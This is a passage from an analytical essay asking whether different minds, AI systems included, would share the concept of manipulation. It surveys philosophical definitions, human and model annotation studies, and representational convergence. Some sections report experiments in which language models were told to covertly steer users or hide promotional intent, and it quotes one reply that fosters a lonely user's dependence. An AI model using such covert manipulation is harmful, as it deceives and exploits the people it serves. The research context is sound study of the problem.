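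Another reader argues that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since every learner has to predict well while using little time and memory. If convergence requires learners to share more than that, the reader thinks the claim becomes weaker and less interesting. This is a good objection for concepts like "object", but it gives less reason to think that different minds would share the concept of manipulation. The same reader guesses that "good" as humans know it is not a natural abstraction.

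The two hypotheses differ when learners share something that isn't universal, such as human text. *An Ontology of Representations* makes the general point that current AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. Agreement between models that all learned from this material fits both hypotheses, so we can't use it to decide between them. We would learn more from a system that had interacted with other agents but had never been trained on text about people.

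The classifiers' failures are also ambiguous, because a defender of natural abstractions could say that the networks were small and limited, and that a more capable learner would find the right concept of an apple. A test of that reply would check whether the disagreements found by search shrink as learners improve, without people correcting each one.

People also disagree about what makes two things similar. One reader points out that two colours can be close together when described by their red, green and blue components but far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If concepts are clusters of similar things, different descriptions will produce different concepts, and learners may agree only because they use similar descriptions.

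The other side replies that natural abstractions needn't be visible clusters. Suppose a computer draws dots from two overlapping sources, then stretches and bends the picture until no clusters remain. You could still work out that there were two sources and make a decent guess at each dot's source, because bending the picture doesn't destroy that information. This argument works only if the learners have the same information in different forms, so it doesn't help a learner that sees the adviser's words but not how the adviser chose them.

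One reader proposes making the hypothesis more precise by training one learner on another's labels and checking whether both extend them to new cases in the same way. For manipulation, you could label only cases that involve lies and then ask about ten new cases that don't. There are 1,024 ways to label ten cases as manipulative or not, so two learners would be unlikely to give the same ten answers by chance. If they did, you would still need to find out whether they had been trained on the same texts.

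### One concept or a few useful ones

John Maxwell separates two claims about natural abstractions. The unique abstraction hypothesis is that people and AI systems will converge on one definitive abstraction. The useful abstraction hypothesis is that a limited number of abstractions are good for prediction, and people use some of them. There may be few enough that an AI system which learned many of them would probably learn ours too.

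The second claim can be true despite a good deal of disagreement. Navigators at different times have thought about voyages differently, depending on their tools, aims and culture, but they may all have chosen from the same short list of ways to think about them. Similarly, a capable learner might represent deception, loss of control and steering towards a fixed conclusion as separate things, whether or not it grouped any of them under one word.

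People would then only have to show the system which of these they meant, which should take far fewer examples than teaching it a new concept. But the candidates have to differ on those examples. The lie about the price doesn't help, because it deceives you, leaves you less able to get what you want and steers you towards a conclusion all at once. The pig stories would separate the candidates better, if people could agree on how to label them.

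## Whether philosophers' definitions pick out one boundary

Philosophers usually test a proposed definition of manipulation by looking for counterexamples, which are either manipulative acts it leaves out or other acts it includes. They haven't yet agreed on a definition, and Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, concludes that every attempt has arguably failed. You might expect careful people arguing over the same examples to have agreed by now if the boundary were plain in the world.

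Philosophers' definitions agree about some cases. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Iago lies, hides his aims, stirs up jealousy and ruins his victim, so almost any definition covers what he does. The definitions disagree about acts that have only some of these features.

### Getting around the target's reason

Some accounts contrast manipulation with rational persuasion and define it as influence that bypasses the target's reason. Their best example is imaginary, but almost everyone would readily call it manipulation if a subliminal message could make you buy a drink without your thinking about it at all.

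Taken literally, though, the bypassing condition is too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of Irving's ten tactics, from charm to nagging, completely bypasses Tonya's deliberation. If "bypassing" covers any non-rational influence, the definition counts dressing up for an interview as manipulation. You could avoid that by treating emotion as part of reason, but then you have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

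Manipulation can also work through good reasoning. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who cares nothing for the environment but learns that voters do. She gives them sound arguments for protecting it and wins the election. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) think this looks like manipulation because she uses the voters purely as instruments, even though the voters are reasonable to accept a good argument for a true conclusion.

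Massimo Renzo's version allows for this. He thinks a manipulator exploits the target's ability to act on reasons, so that the target either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. His view is more plausible than the bypassing view, but it needs an account of which reasons count. The campaigner and the farmer would disagree about whether pigs' suffering is a reason to stop eating sausages.

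### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. This definition fits Iago very well, since he gives Othello false beliefs, baseless suspicions and unwarranted jealousy.

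The relevant ideals are the influencer's own, just as a liar says what he himself thinks is false. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, and Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a case where the choice of standard matters. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden but thinks that everything Bart is in a position to believe supports Trump. So he appeals to Bart's conviction that anyone associated with donkeys deserves office. Bart's new belief is unjustified by Kelly's standards, which makes this trickery. But suppose there is also ample evidence for Biden that Bart can't take in. Klenk isn't sure whether Kelly has manipulated him.

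The usual counterexamples to the view that manipulation is trickery involve pressure. In another of Klenk's cases, Mark tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. She needn't believe anything false, and it may be sensible for her to eat.

Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver hold that such pressure becomes coercion when the incentive is so strong that you couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist it.

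Misdirection is the obvious counterexample to the claim that all manipulation is pressure, because someone who quietly draws your attention away from a drawback exerts no pressure. Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that some manipulation is pressure, but that leaves unexplained what trickery and pressure have in common. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers far more cases than either half alone, but it doesn't explain why the two belong together.

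Noggle more recently tried to explain it with his Mistake Account, which holds that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces akrasia, which is acting against your own better judgement. The account fits a parent who buys an ice cream just to stop a child's nagging while still thinking it a bad idea. It fits Carola less well, because if Mark really would hurt himself, eating a bad lunch may accord with her better judgement.

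### Why an open guilt trip is a problem for hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The target isn't consciously aware of how the influence works and couldn't easily find out by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, takes them to mean that the influencer must succeed in hiding it. On that reading, the Trojan horse was manipulation partly because the Trojans didn't see through it. Their definition fits online platforms, where people worry most about influence they can't see.

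In Barnhill's counterexample, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. Janice can see exactly what her father is doing and why. If he is still manipulating her, manipulation doesn't have to be hidden.

Mike hides neither his methods nor his intention, which is as obvious as that of a teenager who nags for a new phone. His case therefore doesn't fit some philosophers' definition of manipulation as covert in intent. It is also awkward for Noggle's 1996 account, because Mike thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, and so by his own standards he isn't giving her a faulty emotion.

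A defender of the hidden-influence account can say that Mike coerces Janice. Klenk sees the appeal of this reply. When an influence is open, it is hard to say what is wrong with it if the target goes along willingly, and it starts to look like coercion if she goes along unwillingly. Hiddenness distinguishes manipulation from both cases, so a philosopher who drops that requirement needs another way to distinguish it. Still, calling Mike's pleading coercion stretches the word a long way, because Janice could have gone to New York anyway.

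Another problem for the hidden-influence account is that people are often annoyed by an advertisement because they notice that it is meant to manipulate them. Jongepier and Klenk observe that if manipulation were hidden by definition, these people would be misusing the word when they complain of manipulation.

### Not caring whether the target sees a reason

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. A persuader wants you to change your mind because you appreciate the reasons for doing so. A manipulator wants you to change your mind and uses whatever works. More exactly, Klenk gives two conditions and says that an influencer who violates either one manipulates:

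- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
- The method that the influencer chooses would reveal reasons to the target.

A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to act on reasons because she recognises them. Pictures and shows of feeling can do this as well as arguments. The account's best case is Gorin's politician. Her arguments reveal reasons, but she would have said something else entirely if that had won more votes. The account also covers pressure, since the nagging child and the sulking husband do whatever works. Even the shopping adviser's true statement that the shop is closed would count as manipulation if the adviser would have lied had a lie worked better.

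The two conditions may count too many people as manipulators. Read literally, they include a sincere teacher whose explanation only confuses her class, because the method she chose revealed nothing. Klenk presumably doesn't intend this, since he also describes what the honest influencer does as an attempt. He does accept that lovers often manipulate each other and that parents often manipulate small children, usually without doing anything wrong. Jongepier and Klenk admit that the account may be too far from how people ordinarily talk about manipulation.

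An advantage of the account is that it covers influencers who are careless but have no plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries different versions of a web page and keeps whichever gets people to buy more. It might settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers who could all agree that Iago is manipulative disagree about this case. Those who require an intention must either deny that this is manipulation or call it manipulation only in a looser sense. Others hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care.

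### Why nudges divide the accounts

A nudge, in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's sense, is a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better. In the standard example, a cafeteria manager puts the healthy food at eye level so that customers will take more of it.

Iago is deceitful, secretive, selfish and harmful all at once, so we can call him manipulative without deciding which of these traits matters. The cafeteria manager, by contrast, tells no lies and wants the customers to be better off. The food is in plain view, but most customers won't notice that its position affects what they take. This counts as hidden influence if the effect has to be hidden, but not if the arrangement does. Klenk argues that the placement isn't trickery, because the manager wants people to eat salad and doesn't care whether their reasoning is faulty. That same indifference makes it careless,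 though. If manipulation means bypassing reason, then judging the placement requires knowing how it works in the customer's mind, and philosophers haven't agreed on which psychological mechanisms would make a nudge manipulative.

Defenders of nudges often say that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so the manager can't be blamed for choosing which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample. Jones can't help bumping into people on a crowded subway car, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The example shows that an unavoidable influence can still be wrong when someone uses it on purpose, but not that the cafeteria manager is doing anything like what Jones did. Some philosophers also think that nudges can be both manipulative and justified.

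### Five cases

The table applies the accounts to five cases. The guilt trip is Mike's. The default is an employer's pension plan, which enrols staff unless they opt out because the employer knows that most won't bother. The selective facts are the pig stories, which the adviser picked because they would work. The emotional appeal is a charity's photograph of a child who really is hungry. The flatterer is a salesman who praises a customer's taste without meaning it. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats flattery as an ordinary form of manipulation. The philosophers haven't judged all of these cases, so most of the verdicts come from applying their conditions.

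| Case | Bypasses or subverts reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open guilt trip | Arguable: Janice thinks it over, but guilt may distort her thinking | Not by Mike's standards; yes if the guilt is in fact excessive | Yes | No | Yes, if Mike would say whatever worked |
| Pension default | Arguable: it relies on inertia, but staff can still think about it | Arguable: no false belief, but it exploits inattention | No, if opting out is easy | Arguable: the rule is on the form, but few notice its effect | Yes |
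| Selective true facts | Arguable: you reason well from a slanted sample | Arguable: depends on whether your new concern for pigs is excessive, and by whose standards | No | Yes, if you couldn't easily discover the selection | Yes |
| Emotional appeal for a good cause | Only if feeling pity isn't part of reasoning | No, if the pity suits the facts | No, unless refusing becomes painful | No | Depends on whether the charity wants to show the need or just raise money |
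| Flattery | Arguable: the customer still weighs the purchase | Yes | No, unless the customer feels obliged to buy | Yes, if the customer believes it | Yes |

The charity's photograph is the only case that could be a "no" on every account, and only if the charity chose it to show people the need. The table exaggerates the disagreement, because a "no" in the pressure column means only that the act isn't that kind of manipulation. Even without that column, the accounts still disagree about the guilt trip.

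Most of the arguable entries are arguable because the definition leaves a standard open, such as how much guilt Janice should feel or what counts as a reason. A learner could settle some of these entries without sharing anyone's morals, since whether a belief is false doesn't depend on what the learner values. It would have more trouble deciding how much pity a photograph should arouse. The hidden influence account depends least on such standards, so it should be the easiest for an unfamiliar mind to apply, but it is also the account that most plainly gets the open guilt trip wrong.

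### Does the word already condemn?

A thick concept, such as cruelty, both describes and evaluates. If manipulation is a thick concept, calling an act manipulation already criticizes it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes a disagreement about where a definition should start. Marcia Baron takes people's disapproval of manipulation as a fact that an adequate account must explain, while Allen Wood wants to define the term purely descriptively and then examine the morality of the acts it covers.

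Wood argues from how people explain what is wrong with things. If you ask what is bad about social media and someone answers that it manipulates its users, you seem to have learned something. If "manipulation" just meant wrongful influence, the answer would be about as helpful as saying that murder is wrong because it is wrongful killing. This is a good argument against putting "wrongful" into the definition, but it has much less force against a definition in terms of, say, deception, because deception would explain why people disapprove.

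Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security remove him, and we might well applaud. Defenders of thickness can reply that manipulation always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. You may think he did the right thing and still wish he had found another way. This reply seems strained for a play that works on its audience's emotions or a feint in a football match, because neither involves anything to regret.

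The good end doesn't remove the label in any of these examples. People who approve of what Irving did can still call it manipulation. Making someone feel guilty is one of Irving's tactics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that it may not be manipulative if what Tonya wants to do is seriously immoral, presumably because she ought to feel guilty. So a learner might be able to ignore whether the influencer's aim is good but still need to know when guilt is deserved.

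Cohen goes further than Wood and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means to ease a conversation as manipulation, and he thinks social life depends on a good deal of this. He adds in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that no feature that would make an act wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. On this view, manipulation is morally neutral, and people can use it well or badly. Some evolutionary psychologists use the word even more neutrally, almost as a synonym for "influence".

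If the concept is thick, a learner with other values would have to consult a model of what people disapprove of whenever a new kind of case came up. If the concept is descriptive, the learner might find the boundary by itself. The neutral view makes the concept easiest for different minds to share, but it also makes sharing it less useful, because an AI system that classed soothing words and Iago's plot together would still have to learn which of them its overseers object to.

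Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. On her view, the concept matters less than people often assume, because a learner could respect those rights without having to learn the boundary of manipulation. But someone would have to show that every clearly wrongful case infringes a right, and that we have independent grounds for believing in those rights.

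### Three ways to read the disagreement

Trickery and pressure work so differently that the word "manipulation" may cover two or more concepts. In another example from Rudinow, Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, and the admitting officer refuses. He climbs a water tower and convinces the police that he is suicidal. They bring him back, and the clinic's rules force the officer to admit him. Smith seems to have manipulated both the police and the officer, but he deceived only the police. The officer knows what Smith is doing, and only his situation has changed. Claudia Mills prefers to keep the word for influence on the mind, while the political scientist William Riker applied it to gerrymandering and the strategic ordering of votes. So philosophers don't begin from quite the same list of cases.

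Manipulation may instead be a single concept with vague edges. Felicia Ackerman lists features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, and says that none is necessary or sufficient. Cohen develops this into what he calls a cluster concept, held together by the image of operating a person like a machine. An act fits that image better if, for instance, it exploits a weakness or the target can't see how it works. This account describes the range of cases better than any stricter definition. But the image depends on a contrast between handling a machine and dealing with a person, and Byrnes expects this contrast to mean less and less to a system that predicts people very well.

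Or there may be one precise concept that nobody has analysed well enough yet. Philosophers began studying ordinary manipulation for its own sake only fairly recently, and the newer accounts handle cases that older ones could not. Philosophers are still working on these accounts. For example, Noggle's forthcoming article *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026) discusses the main elements of his theory.

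The pattern of counterexamples best fits a concept with vague edges, or perhaps a small group of related concepts. Accounts that are widened to cover pressure tend to become less accurate elsewhere, as Klenk's does when it takes in parents and lovers. If philosophers were closing in on a single precise condition, each repair should leave fewer unresolved cases. The disagreements also keep returning to deception, pressure, concealment and indifference to reasons, which fits Maxwell's idea of a few useful abstractions better than the idea of a single definitive one.

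### What a missing definition shows

People share many concepts that they can't define. Jongepier and Klenk give love, consciousness and species as examples, and they borrow a comparison with mountains. Nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mountain without stipulating them, but geologists still study mountains and climbers still climb them.

You can put rough numbers on how little a missing definition tells you. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 95% of the concepts that different minds would share resist definition, and that 99% of those they wouldn't share do too. If you began by giving manipulation a 50% chance of being shared, then learning that nobody can define it should lower that to

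(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49%

Disagreement about cases is better evidence against a single boundary than the lack of a definition is. People who can't define "mountain" still agree about many mountains and disagree mostly about small hills. The disputed cases of manipulation include very common kinds of influence, such as the layout of an ordinary cafeteria or a true story told for effect.

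Even if philosophers agreed on a definition, that wouldn't tell us much about other minds, because philosophers read the same papers and discuss the same play. Jongepier and Klenk warn that philosophers' intuitions may be peculiar to rich Western societies. A definition that satisfied every philosopher could still describe a boundary that only people with a similar upbringing would draw.

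## Whether people and language models label the same exchanges as manipulation

Philosophers test their definitions of manipulation on cases chosen for their difficulty. In annotation studies, researchers use a cruder method. They give people a set of conversations and ask which ones contain manipulation. If people share a boundary that they can't put into words, their answers should reveal it. Language models can label the same conversations, so researchers can also check whether a different kind of learner sorts them as people do.

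### Correcting agreement for chance

Raters can agree often without having much in common. Suppose two people each call 90% of dialogues manipulative, picking them at random. They will both say yes to about 81% of the dialogues and both say no to about 1%, so they will agree on 82% without reading a word. A chance-corrected statistic measures how far raters get from this baseline towards perfect agreement:

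(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this invented example, two pairs of raters each label 100 dialogues.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "manipulative" | 40 | 85 |
| Both say "not manipulative" | 40 | 5 |
| They disagree | 20 (10 each way) | 10 (5 each way) |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Corrected score | 0.60 | 0.44 |

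The second pair agree more often but score lower, because nearly all of their agreement is on a label that both use almost every time. Of the 15 dialogues that at least one of them considered harmless, they agree on only five.

This calculation for two raters is called Cohen's kappa, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle ratings on a scale, where it penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Researchers commonly describe scores between about 0.4 and 0.6 as moderate agreement.

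### How far people agree

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether people agree on what counts as manipulation, using dialogues from film scripts. The researchers gave 17 college students tutorials, then had three of them judge whether each dialogue contained mental manipulation. They defined this as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.596.

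You can reconstruct that figure from the published counts. All three raters agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues. When three raters split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so pairs of raters agreed about 82% of the time overall. The raters chose "manipulative" about 66% of the time, which would produce 55% agreement by chance. The score is therefore

(0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.60

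A quality review cut the dialogues from 4,876 to 4,000 and may have removed some of the most confusing ones. But Wang and colleagues had searched the scripts for dialogues that looked manipulative, so the students saw few of the plainly innocent conversations that everyone would label the same way.

Agreement was lower in a study of reality television. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 dialogues from *Survivor*, a show whose contestants scheme to vote each other out. Five undergraduates labelled the dialogues, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.429. The students found anger and shaming fairly straightforward to label, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

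Recognising those three probably depends on facts that the words alone don't reveal. To know whether a denial is manipulative, for example, you usually need to know whether the speaker did what they are denying. A contestant who says "I never voted against you" may be lying to keep an ally or honestly correcting a mistake. Shaming is easier to recognise from the words alone.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues had 1,035 participants in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six versions of the experiment, the model had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The incentive was harmful in two of those versions and meant to benefit the user in the other two.

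Two trained raters then read a small sample of the conversations. The table shows how well they agreed.

| What they judged | Sample | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the model pursued a hidden incentive (1–5) | 17 conversations | 76.5% | 0.80 |
| How manipulative the model was (1–5) | 17 conversations | 35.3% | 0.61 |
| How personalised its replies were (1–5) | 17 conversations | 35.3% | 0.46 |
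| Which tactic it used | 98 turns | 55.1% | 0.47 |

The raters gave exactly the same manipulation score to only six of the 17 conversations. Alpha is much higher than that suggests because it counts a 3 versus a 4 as a mild disagreement.

The raters agreed most about the hidden incentive, which concerns what the model was trying to do. This fits the guess that different minds would share the components of manipulation more readily than the boundary people draw around them. But the raters agreed less about which tactic the model was using than about how manipulative it was overall, so breaking the judgement into parts doesn't always increase agreement. The sample is also so small that a few different answers could change which questions had the most agreement.

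The raters' manipulation scores separated all four steered versions from the two controls almost perfectly, even though two of the hidden aims were benevolent. If people called influence manipulative only when they disliked its purpose, as Byrnes's emotive conjugation suggests, the benevolent versions should have scored lower. But Shen and colleagues treat whether something is manipulation as a separate question from whether it is wrong, so their raters may have learned to ignore the purpose.

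### What people respond to when they say "manipulation"

Agreement scores can't show which features of an exchange raters respond to. Dekker (2024) asked people about such features directly in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*. The 100 Dutch respondents saw a fictitious campaign that used social norms to change how people use energy. Each version named either the government or an energy supplier as the source, and only some versions gave a reason for the goal. Respondents rated how manipulative the campaign was, and how far it bypassed their reason, tricked them, hid its influence or showed indifference to whether they had reasons to comply.

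Dekker concludes that bypassed rationality and indifference help determine whether people perceive manipulation, while trickery and covertness are not significant predictors. The detailed results support the claim about bypassed rationality but not the one about indifference. Ratings of bypassed rationality correlated with ratings of manipulation at 0.42, and their effect was just significant when the features were analysed together (p = .043). Indifference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .071), and its simple correlation with manipulation was close to zero (−0.09).

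Trickery and covertness correlated weakly but significantly with manipulation (0.21 and 0.22). Both also had correlations above 0.5 with bypassed rationality, so they may have added little once the analysis included it. When respondents described manipulation in their own words, 19 mentioned something like bypassing reason, 18 mentioned trickery and nine mentioned covertness. The study therefore doesn't show that people don't associate manipulation with tricks.

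The result for indifference fits poorly with the view of Klenk, who helped to supervise the thesis and defines manipulation as careless influence. Respondents found campaigns that gave no reasons more indifferent and more covert, but not more manipulative. Klenk could reply that his account describes what manipulation is, even if people don't always recognise it.

Disapproval didn't seem to explain the label either. Respondents with a negative attitude to the campaign were no more likely to call it manipulative, and neither were climate sceptics. More than half of the respondents agreed that manipulation can be acceptable. These results are slight evidence against the idea that people mainly use "manipulation" for influence they dislike. But the respondents were a highly educated convenience sample judging one mild campaign, and people may use the word differently when they are angry with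 someone they know.

### Models as raters

The first comparisons found low agreement between models and people. While building their dataset, Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 film dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative, and accepted only 464 of them. When Khanna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the manipulation techniques in the *Survivor* dialogues, its accuracy was 42% with the best of four prompting methods. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

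Shen and colleagues gave a language model the same instructions as their human raters and found a correlation of 0.57 between the model's ratings and the human ones, but they don't specify which of the ratings this figure covers. If it is based on about 17 conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

Two raters' scores can also correlate strongly when one rater scores much lower than the other, because correlation measures only whether the scores rise and fall together. On the five-point scale for pursuing a hidden incentive, the human raters gave the steered conversations an average of 4.54 and the controls 1.42. The model's averages were 2.17 and 1.17. Both ranked the steered conversations higher, but if a score of 3 or more counted as a yes, the human average for those conversations would be a yes and the model's would be a no.

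The best evidence on whether models agree with one another comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which language models recommended e-books and, in some versions of the study, secretly promoted a random fifth of them. The researchers listed 11 strategies that the models used to make a book more or less attractive. Two researchers and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then looked for each strategy in the same 75 book descriptions. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for some of the strategies.

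| Strategy | Two researchers | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the catalogue shows to be false | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Unverifiable claims that readers disliked the book | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Unverifiable claims that readers or critics admired it | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Presenting the book as a special fit for the user | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Flat description that gives no reason for interest | 0.67 | 0.68 |
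| Caveats that discourage the user | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 11 strategies | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The models agreed with one another less than the researchers did. Salvi and colleagues say this is particularly true of the more subjective categories, but the table only partly supports this. The models agreed least on false claims, which anyone can check against the catalogue. They agreed slightly more than the researchers did on flat descriptions, the category the researchers found hardest.

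The low score for false claims is partly due to the effect seen in the first table. All three models gave the same answer for 92% of the descriptions, but because false claims were rare, nearly all of that agreement was about their absence. The researchers also had an advantage because they seem to have written the definitions and refined them over several rounds of discussion, while the models had only the written instructions. When the study counted a strategy as present only if all three models found it, the result closely matched the researchers' consensus (kappa 0.88).

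None of these strategies is the same as manipulation. For example, a shop assistant who calls a novel a must-read is using one, but few people would call that manipulative. The study shows that people and models can both apply a detailed list of techniques quite consistently when given the relevant facts. It doesn't test whether they would agree on which techniques amount to manipulation in which circumstances.

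The shoppers noticed much less than the raters did. When a model actively promoted the sponsored books, 61% of participants chose one, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page. Only 22% of the people the model tried to persuade reported noticing any bias, and this fell to 15% when the model also had instructions to hide its intent. So people who agree on a label as onlookers might not apply it if they were in the conversation themselves.

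### Definitions in current evaluations

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. On this view, manipulation always does some harm, even if it fails. The study contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerabilities only if doing so causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

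A general definition like DeepMind's is hard to apply to thousands of conversations, so Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight specific cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They compared its labels with 5,401 human annotations of 499 model responses. In the public policy conversations, it found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model being tested was told to use such cues, and in 8.8% when that model was given only a covert goal.

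The study also measures whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. It calls this persuasive efficacy rather than manipulation, because someone may have changed their mind for good reasons. An evaluation that reported the same measurement as "manipulation" would also count successful honest arguments.

These choices can lead to different verdicts on the same exchange. Shen and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they feel alone and have nobody to talk to. A model with a hidden incentive to make users dependent might reply that it can be the one place they come to, since it knows how introverted they are. The table applies five standards to that reply. The researchers haven't compared the standards this way, so the verdicts are this report's.

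| Standard | Is the reply manipulation? |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: influence or control for the manipulator's benefit | Yes, if the user's dependence benefits the company |
| Shen and colleagues: hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities | Yes, because the incentive is hidden and the reply uses the person's loneliness |
| Akbulut and colleagues: the eight cues | Probably not, because the reply contains no threat, guilt, false urgency or other listed cue |
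| EU AI Act | Prohibited only if significant harm results or is likely |
| Change in the user's beliefs | Only if the user comes to rate AI as a better source of support |

The third verdict follows from the shorter list that makes DeepMind's general definition measurable. Under the general definition itself, the reply may well be manipulative. A model trained to avoid the eight cues could still send the lonely user this message.

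The last row could very often give a different result from the others. Shen and colleagues took prompts from four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation or persuasion and ran them on all 1,035 of their conversations. Hardly any of the scores were related to how much the user's belief changed. The correlation was −0.02 for the prompt based on *MentalManip* and 0.14 for the best predictor, a general rating of persuasiveness. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that how often a model used manipulative cues didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded. An evaluation based on labels and one based on opinion change could therefore identify quite different conversations as manipulative.

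### Two kinds of disagreement

A kappa of about 0.6 is well above chance and well below what you would expect for an obvious category. Raters can get this score because they make careless mistakes or because they use different rules. Suppose two raters use the same rule, which makes half of the dialogues manipulative, and each mislabels 11% of them through carelessness. They will agree on about 80% of the dialogues, which gives a kappa of 0.61. Now suppose two other raters never make mistakes, but the first counts guilt trips as manipulation and the second doesn't. If the first calls 60 of 100 dialogues manipulative and the second calls only 40 of those 60 manipulative, they also agree on 80%, and their kappa is 0.62.

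The first pair share a concept but apply it carelessly, while the second pair have different concepts. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by asking the raters to label the same exchanges again a month later. The first pair would disagree with their own earlier answers about as often as with each other, while the second pair would each give exactly the same answers as before. The campaigner and the farmer would presumably behave like the second pair when judging the adviser's pig stories.

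A third possibility is that raters disagree because they lack context. Raters who see only a transcript have to guess what the speakers know and intend, and two people with the same concept of manipulation can guess differently. In the e-book study, the model steered people largely through the contrast between its descriptions. A flat summary of one novel is harmless on its own, but it helps steer people when the model writes flat summaries mainly for the books it isn't promoting. If missing context is the problem, raters who also see the influencer's instructions should agree more often, but the instructions will help much less if raters apply different rules for what counts as manipulation.

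High agreement also doesn't necessarily show that labellers share a concept of manipulation. The students who labelled films and reality shows had training and written definitions, so their agreement came partly from following the same instructions. Agreement involving models may come from shared training text, and some models may have been trained on the public datasets, including the labels.

The people in these studies also had a lot in common. All four studies that measured agreement between human raters used conversations in English, and most of the raters were students or researchers. Akbulut and colleagues studied people in India, the UK and the US, and found that results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most comparisons. But they measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, so the difference doesn't show that people in India would label the conversations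 differently. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same exchanges, with the same background information, to people in each country who hadn't first learned someone else's definition of manipulation.

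## Whether the internal representations of different models converge

Two models can give the same labels while using different rules, so researchers have also compared what happens inside models. Each layer of a model turns an input, such as a sentence or picture, into a long list of numbers called a representation. You can think of this list as a position in space, where inputs that the model treats similarly tend to lie close together. If very different models arranged their inputs in much the same way, it would be more plausible that they share particular concepts, perhaps including manipulation.

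Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claimed that neural networks with different training data and objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph and its caption depend on the same scene, so a system that learned enough from either kind of data should end up with the same model of the world behind them. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

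Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar internal representations than those that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. The highest similarity score was about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

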